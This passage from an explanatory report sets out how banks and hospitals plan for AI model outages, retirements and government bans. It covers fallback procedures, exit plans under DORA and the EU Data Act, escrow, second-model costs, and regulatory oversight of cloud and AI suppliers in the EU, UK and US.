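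The Solicitors Journal advises financial firms to ask whether the supplier can keep delivering the service, within agreed limits, when the AI is offline. For the loan assistant, those limits might be a two-day delay for ordinary applications and no delay for a customer about to lose a house purchase. Loan officers would read the payslips themselves, starting with urgent cases. The bank should practise this for a morning each year so staff keep the skill. The fallback for the notes tool is simpler because doctors can type their own notes, but the hospital has to decide whether to shorten clinic lists while they do.

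### What an exit plan has to contain

If outages recur or the vendor makes a change the bank can't accept, the bank's remaining remedy is to leave. Article 28 of DORA requires an exit strategy for every ICT service that supports a critical or important function. The bank must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the service its customers receive. The plan must identify alternatives and show how the bank would securely move its data to them. The bank must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. Regulation 2024/1773 also requires the plan to be realistic, with a timetable that fits the contract's termination terms. A nine-month plan is therefore inadequate if the vendor can leave after three months.

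The bank needs two plans for the loan assistant. If the bank wants to replace the vendor, it needs another application or enough people to do the work. If the vendor has to replace the model, the bank keeps the same application and needs proof that it still works. Banks' exit plans concentrate on the vendor because that is who they have a contract with. But models are replaced much more often than vendors, so the bank will probably need the second plan sooner.

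A bank leaving its vendor needs more than its data, which is relatively easy to recover. The Solicitors Journal lists other things it needs for a good transition, including the vendor's library of prompts, workflow settings, test data and a record of how the AI-supported process worked. It also advises requiring the supplier to keep decision logs for a fixed time after the contract ends, in case a regulator asks about an old decision. Vendors will often regard the prompts as their product and refuse to hand them over, but the bank can still insist on getting its own test payslips, its loan officers' corrections and a description of the rules the assistant applied. It can use these to test whether a replacement does the work it needs.

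Under Article 1(k) of the European Commission's subcontracting regulation, banks must consider, before signing, whether subcontracting would make the service harder to transfer. It probably would make the loan assistant harder to transfer if the developer's model had been fine-tuned on the vendor's own examples, because the fine-tuned model usually can't leave the developer's servers. If the bank holds the contract with the host, it can at least keep the model when it leaves the vendor.

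### Switching under the EU Data Act

Since 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act has given customers of cloud and similar services, not just banks, the right to switch suppliers. The contract may require no more than two months' notice. The supplier then normally has up to 30 days to complete the move, during which it must keep the service running and help the customer. If meeting that deadline is technically impossible, the supplier must explain why and may take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the period once, and has at least 30 days after it ends to retrieve its data. Suppliers may charge no more than their own costs for the switch until 12 January 2027, and nothing from that date.

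The bank can use these rights against the vendor, and the vendor against its model host, if the services fit the Act's definition. The definition covers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources, which includes most hosted software and probably hosted models. Products built for one customer get lighter rules, though how the Act treats them is less clear. In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the rules further for custom-made services and for smaller suppliers with older contracts, so the bank should check whether an exception now covers its vendor.

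For an AI product, the Act does much more to help a customer move its data than to reproduce the product's behaviour. A switching customer is entitled to its inputs and outputs, but not to the supplier's trade secrets, which would usually include the model and may include the vendor's prompts. Suppliers of basic computing infrastructure must help the customer get equivalent results on a new service, but suppliers of software need only offer open interfaces and export data in a common format. The bank could therefore receive all its payslips and summaries on time and free of charge, but still lack a system that can read new payslips.

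### Why escrow seldom helps

Software buyers have traditionally guarded against a supplier's collapse with escrow, in which a neutral company holds the source code and releases it if the supplier fails. This can work for the loan assistant's own software. The vendor could deposit its code, prompts and settings, and update the deposit with each release. Another developer could then maintain the assistant, as long as the assistant still had a model to call.

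Escrow seldom works for the model. The trained weights, the numbers that make up the model, are the developer's most valuable asset, and it won't deposit them for one vendor's customer. Even if it did, the bank would need expensive specialised servers, software to run the model efficiently and staff who can operate both. An escrow agreement triggered by insolvency also wouldn't help if a solvent developer retired an old version, which is much more likely.

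A model with downloadable weights solves part of this problem without escrow. If the vendor built the assistant on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the vendor or the bank could keep a copy and run the same version for years. They would have to provide the servers and fix any security weaknesses themselves, but that may be acceptable to a bank whose main concern is losing a version it has carefully tested.

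### When a government orders customers to leave

A supplier can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its service. The US Department of Defense had used Claude since 2024, and in autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

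On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology over a dispute about weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon had six months to phase it out, Ma (2026) reported in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*. Other agencies moved at once. The Treasury and the departments of State and of Health and Human Services confirmed that they would comply, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026). The State Department moved its chatbot to an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1. The head of the housing finance regulator announced that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large financial institutions that back much of the American mortgage market, were ending all use of Anthropic's products, Satter and Rozen reported for Reuters.

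The government also announced a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all defence contractors, so the ban, read literally, could have stopped Amazon's AWS from offering Claude to the vendor of a hospital's notes tool.

Court rulings have since been split. In March, the California court suspended the president's order, and the government's purchasing agency, GSA, restored access to Anthropic's products. In August, the court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, including its challenge to the ban on contractors. But the Pentagon had also relied on a separate procurement law, whose cases go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September, that court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one (CCIA, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*,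 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, objects that the ruling lets the government treat openly negotiated limits on use as a security risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, while the wider ban remains blocked.

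The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's products is evidence of how long an exit can take. On 6 March, it ordered the products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeal ruling. In June, its technology chief said the transition was roughly two-thirds complete, the news site MeriTalk reports. A government lawyer later said the Pentagon intended to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. That is almost seven months after the order, even though the Pentagon has a huge budget and every reason to hurry. The Pentagon has far more systems than a bank, and the court cases complicated its timetable, but a bank that expects to replace a model in a few weeks should have tested that assumption.

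Contracts can do only a little about a government order to stop using a model. DORA requires the vendor to keep the service running during a transition period, but the vendor can't do that with a model it is no longer allowed to use. Its contract may also excuse failures caused by government action. The bank should limit that clause to excusing the vendor from paying compensation, so that the vendor still has to give immediate notice, return data and move to an alternative model if one exists.

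### What a tested second model costs

The most useful preparation for a model's retirement, outage or ban is a second model that the vendor has already tested in the loan assistant. Whether the second model helps depends on what it has in common with the first.

| Fallback | If a cloud region fails | If the developer retires the model | If the developer's models become unavailable for legal reasons |
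|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, another region of the same cloud | Usually works | Doesn't work | Doesn't work |
| Same model, another cloud company | Works | May work for a while, if that company keeps it longer | Doesn't work |
| Another developer's model, same cloud region | Doesn't work | Works | Works |
| Another developer's model, another cloud company | Works | Works | Works |

The last option offers the most protection and takes the most work. A prompt that makes one model list gross and net pay separately may lead another to combine them, so the vendor has to rewrite its prompts and check the format of every answer. The bank must assess a second host's contract, security and locations, and get the same audit rights from that host. Loan officers need to know that the new summaries may contain different kinds of mistakes.

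An invented budget gives a sense of the scale, at €800 for each day of staff time.

| Work | Days to set up | Days each year |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting the vendor's prompts and software | 25 | 10 |
| Running the 500 test payslips and examining errors | 15 | 12 |
| Reviewing the second host and its contract | 15 | 4 |
| Training loan officers and practising the switch | 5 | 4 |
| **Total** | **60 (€48,000)** | **30 (€24,000)** |

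Set-up costs 8% of the bank's yearly fee, and upkeep costs 4%. The vendor can spread its own part of the cost over all its customers, so a bank should resist paying for all of that part. The expense seems worthwhile for the loan assistant but clearly isn't for the tool that drafts emails.

Validation would make up a larger share of a hospital's costs, since clinicians have to compare notes with recordings and their time is scarce. A hospital might reasonably choose a cheaper version, where the vendor keeps a second model ready but the hospital validates it only when a model retirement or legal dispute looks likely. Doctors would then have to type their own notes during a sudden outage, which most hospitals can manage for a day.

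Whatever the institution chooses, it should occasionally use the second model for real work. If the vendor sends a normal day's payslips to the second model each quarter, someone will discover problems such as an expired access key or a usage limit that nobody raised while the first model is still running.

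## What regulators can reach without a contract

Having a tested second model lets a bank leave a developer, but it doesn't help the bank learn what the developer is doing in the meantime. Financial authorities can sometimes find out, because the law in the EU, the UK and the US lets them question and inspect certain technology suppliers directly, whatever the contracts say. In the EU and the UK, these powers cover only critical third parties, which are suppliers the authorities have designated because their failure could disrupt much of the financial system. As of early December 2026, the designated suppliers include the largest cloud companies but no specialist model developer.

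Suppliers cause enough ICT failures to justify regulators' attention. The first annual DORA report attributes a third of ICT failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). For France alone, Denis Beau of the Banque de France put the share at 60% of major incidents (První zprávy, 2026, *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?*). His figure includes incidents that involved a supplier only indirectly, which may explain much of the difference.

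### How the EU chooses whom to oversee

Article 31 of DORA tells the three European Supervisory Authorities to consider four things about a supplier:

- how badly a large failure would affect financial services, given the number and size of the firms that use the supplier;
- how important those firms are to the financial system;
- how much firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions;
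- how hard it would be to replace.

The authorities count a firm's reliance on a supplier whether it buys directly or through subcontractors, so a model developer could qualify even if few banks have a contract with it. They get much of their evidence from the registers of ICT contracts that banks must keep. If every bank that uses the loan assistant registers only the vendor, the developer will look less important than it is.

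In November 2025, the authorities designated 19 companies. The grouping in this table is approximate because several do more than one kind of work.

| Main business | Designated companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing | AWS, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Software and financial data | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk, SAP |
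| Telecoms | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM also develop models, but none of them is mainly a model developer. DORA requires the authorities to update the list every year. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), published on 3 December, still refers to the 19 designations of November 2025 and confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI are not among them.

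### What an EU overseer can demand

One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each designated company. It can demand documents, including contracts, audit reports and information about companies the supplier has outsourced work to. It can also question staff, enter premises and examine systems. Afterwards it can issue recommendations on such things as security, subcontracting and the terms on which the supplier sells to financial firms. An overseer could, for instance, recommend that a designated developer open its audits to its vendors' regulated customers, access that a small vendor would struggle to negotiate.

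A company that withholds information or obstructs an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a developer with yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

The company also faces the penalty if it fails to report what it has done about a recommendation, but not if it declines to follow one. It has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain its refusal, and the overseer can publicise a refusal it finds unconvincing. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. That would also hurt the banks, which could need their exit plans because of a dispute they had no part in. První zprávy reports that Beau doubted the overseers' powers were enough to make the largest technology companies change, and his doubt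 seems justified given how the penalties work.

Overseers also have less power outside the EU, where they can inspect premises only if the company consents and the local authority, once notified, doesn't object. Some of the designated companies are EU subsidiaries of American groups, and Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud companies could still be limited. Regulators would probably have even less control over an American model developer, because cloud companies have data centres in Europe to inspect, while the people who trained the model, and their records of what changed between versions, may all be in California.

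### What officials said in Paris about AI developers

At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, European officials indicated that dedicated AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future. Business Quarter reports that Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework, but there is no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reports that the officials signalled that DORA "could eventually reach" such companies.

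DORA lets suppliers apply for designation, which would place them under an overseer, and gives the authorities six months to decide. A developer that sells to banks might prefer dealing with one expert inspection team to answering hundreds of questionnaires. It might also hope that designation would reassure customers, although it would have to pay oversight fees.

Financial firms may use a designated developer from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. OpenAI and Anthropic already have Irish companies, so this is unlikely to be an obstacle for them.

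For the loan assistant, the main benefit of oversight would be access to evidence that the bank can't get. An overseer could demand the developer's test results and its log of changes between model versions, and the developer couldn't cite its lack of a contract with the bank as a reason to refuse. DORA requires overseers to assess the quality of services and how suppliers test their systems, so they would have grounds to ask how the developer checks a new version for errors. But they would be looking for risks to the financial system, so they probably wouldn't test whether one vendor's product confuses gross and net pay.

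Designation would also not solve the bank's contract problem. Regulation 2025/532 requires the subcontractor to give access to the bank as well as to the authorities, and an overseer's statutory power does not give the bank access.

### The UK's four companies

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them jointly. International Adviser reported in July 2026 that the first four suppliers designated were regional subsidiaries of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. All four groups are also on the EU's list. The British and EU authorities signed a cooperation agreement in January 2026 that should spare these companies some duplicate requests.

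Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the Treasury to designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of 2026 and complained that the government had been slow to use its powers. Breeden (2026) replied for the Bank of England in April, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that an AI supplier could be designated if its failure or disruption would threaten financial stability. The July designations covered the cloud companies in the committee's request, but no specialist AI developer.

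The Bank was cautious because it believed financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI, or agents that act on their own, in a way that endangered the system, though it expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly". The large share of outside suppliers in the regulators' October survey makes the committee's request look more reasonable. But the case for designating a developer depends on how many essential services would stop if that developer failed, and a count of outside suppliers doesn't show how many of them use the same model.

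Seers reports in *Financial services AI dangers highlighted by regulator's review* that Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the FCA, urged the regulator in July to consider regulating large language models because of their growing influence on consumers' financial decisions. He also warned about firms' reliance on a handful of technology companies, which is a different problem. Neither regulating the advice a chatbot gives to savers nor designating the loan assistant's developer would solve both.

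If an AI supplier has not been designated, UK banks can still use a voluntary model for dividing security responsibilities between AI suppliers and financial firms. An industry group that the Bank of England co-chairs published the model, which Breeden describes as "an agreed baseline". It gives neither side a legal right, but a bank could attach it to a contract and ask the supplier to show who performs each task.

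### An American law from 1962

US regulators can examine a supplier's work for a bank without designating the supplier first. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, if a bank has clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical or similar functions performed for it, "by contract or otherwise", the federal agency that examines the bank can examine that work as though the bank were doing it on its own premises. A US bank's loan assistant checks payslips and lists missing documents, which is clerical work by most definitions, so the vendor probably falls within the Act.

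It is less certain that the agencies can examine the developer. The words "or otherwise" suggest that a direct contract isn't essential, and the bank does cause the model to read its applicants' payslips. The developer could answer that it performs a service for the vendor and doesn't know the bank exists. Even if the agencies had the power, they couldn't examine every company that supplies software to a bank's vendors, and would have to choose those that pose the greatest risk.

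In practice, regulators focus much of their attention on core service providers, the companies that run banks' central systems for accounts and payments. On 11 September 2026, bank and credit union regulators proposed more oversight of these companies. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports the regulators' view that the companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. The article calls the proposal both guidance and a rule. The difference matters to banks because US supervisory guidance doesn't have the force of law.

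Banks make the same complaints about model developers, but a specialist developer isn't a core service provider in the ordinary sense. The proposal could still help a bank that gets AI features through its core provider, because that provider would have to answer more questions about them. It would probably not help a bank that buys the loan assistant from a separate vendor.

### Whether oversight relieves the bank of its own checks

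The authorities do not accept oversight of a supplier such as AWS as a substitute for a bank's own checks. EU financial firms keep their duties on contracts, continuity and incidents even when an authority oversees the supplier, as Business Quarter notes. UK firms remain responsible for due diligence, risk management and contingency planning, and the UK rules forbid a designated company from implying that the regulators have approved or endorsed it.

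Supervisors also still check the banks themselves. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, plans a targeted review of their dependence on cloud services, according to Libnanews' *Banques : la BCE va examiner leur dépendance au cloud* (2026). It plans this review even though the three largest cloud companies have been on the EU's list for a year.

There is a reasonable case for relieving banks of some checks, since a bank's auditors are unlikely to learn much more at a data centre that an overseer's specialists have just spent weeks inspecting. But the bank usually can't read what the specialists found, and the methods that Regulation 2024/1773 lists for checking a supplier don't include relying on an overseer's work. The overseer and the bank also assess different things. The overseer might find that a cloud company recovers well from outages, while the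 bank needs to know whether it can process loan applications during the two days that recovery takes.

What a bank can see depends on the country.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which suppliers | 19 designated companies | Four designated companies | Companies that perform certain services for banks, with no designation |
| Main powers | Information, inspections, recommendations, penalties for not cooperating | Rules, information, investigations, directions | Examination as if the bank did the work itself |
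| What a bank may see | The risks identified in recommendations, through its own supervisor | Test results and a summary of the supplier's yearly self-assessment, from the supplier | The main part of the examination report, if the bank has a contract with the company |
| Specialist model developers | None designated | None designated | Possible in principle |

The EU's method gives the bank the least detail, but once its supervisor has passed on a risk, the bank must take that risk into account. If it doesn't, the supervisor can eventually order it to stop using the service. The UK's method is probably more useful day to day, because the information comes straight from the supplier. But suppliers owe that information to firms that use their services, and a bank whose only link to AWS is the loan assistant's vendor may have trouble showing that it counts as one.

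The US report may be the most informative of the three, but only banks with a contract can get it. A bank could get the report on its vendor if the agencies had examined the vendor, but probably not one on the developer. The report is also confidential, so the bank couldn't simply forward it to the vendor and ask for an explanation.

### Whether overseeing a cloud company covers the models it hosts

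AWS, Google and Microsoft sell access to many of the models that banks use, and all three are on both lists. Inspecting the cloud company covers part of what a bank needs to know about these models, and how much it covers depends on who runs the model. The table assumes an EU overseer has full powers over the cloud company and none over the developer.

| Question about the loan assistant | If the cloud company runs the model | If the developer runs it on rented servers |
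|---|---|---|
| Are the machines secure and backed up? | Yes | Yes |
| Who can read stored payslips? | Yes | Only as far as the cloud company's own staff are concerned |
| Did someone install the new version correctly? | Yes | No |
| Why does the new version misread pay? | No | No |

If the vendor buys the model through Bedrock, AWS operates it, so an overseer can ask AWS how long it keeps payslips, which staff review them and how it tests a new version before release. AWS has a copy of the model but not the developer's training data or the developer's record of what changed in the model. An overseer can also ask AWS about companies it has outsourced work to, but a developer that only licenses a model to AWS is arguably not doing any of AWS's work.

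If the vendor uses the developer's own service, the overseer can establish only that the cloud company's building is secure and its servers work. The developer, not the cloud company, controls the software that receives the payslips, the accounts of the staff who can read them and the decision to replace the model. Claude in Microsoft Foundry is an example, because Anthropic operates it. Microsoft's place on the EU's list therefore doesn't mean that an overseer supervises Anthropic, the company that handles the data.

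Designating the developers would close most of this gap for popular models, but it would help little when a vendor downloads a model and runs it itself, since the developer may provide no continuing service for regulators to oversee.

### Whether hospitals have an equivalent

No authority in the EU, the UK or the US has a list of critical AI suppliers to hospitals like the lists for banks. Hospitals have several partial substitutes, each covering a different part of the notes tool.

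In the US, HHS has direct powers over business associates, including periodic audits. These powers cover the vendor and AWS, but only on the protection of patient data. HHS doesn't check whether losing one model host would stop half the hospitals in a state from using their notes tools. In the EU, national authorities can inspect cloud companies under NIS2, but they do so for the whole economy, not hospitals in particular, and no one has to tell the hospital what they find.

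The UK may come closest with its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would let the regulators of essential services, including healthcare, designate critical suppliers and impose security duties on them. A large company that hosts AI models could in principle be designated. But the bill covers cybersecurity and continuity, so it wouldn't give anyone a reason to examine the quality of clinical notes.

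Hospitals also benefit from the oversight that banks receive. If a financial overseer persuades AWS to fix a weakness in its access controls, the fix may protect consultation transcripts as well as payslips on the same systems. But the overseer has no duty to hospitals and won't ask whether AWS's 30-day retention suits medical records.

For an EU hospital, the nearest equivalent with power over the model itself is the AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines. These powers apply to Anthropic even when AWS hosts Claude. The Office uses them to enforce the AI Act's rules for models. It could penalise Anthropic for giving vendors inadequate documentation, but it has no duty to find out why a new version omits allergies from one hospital's notes.
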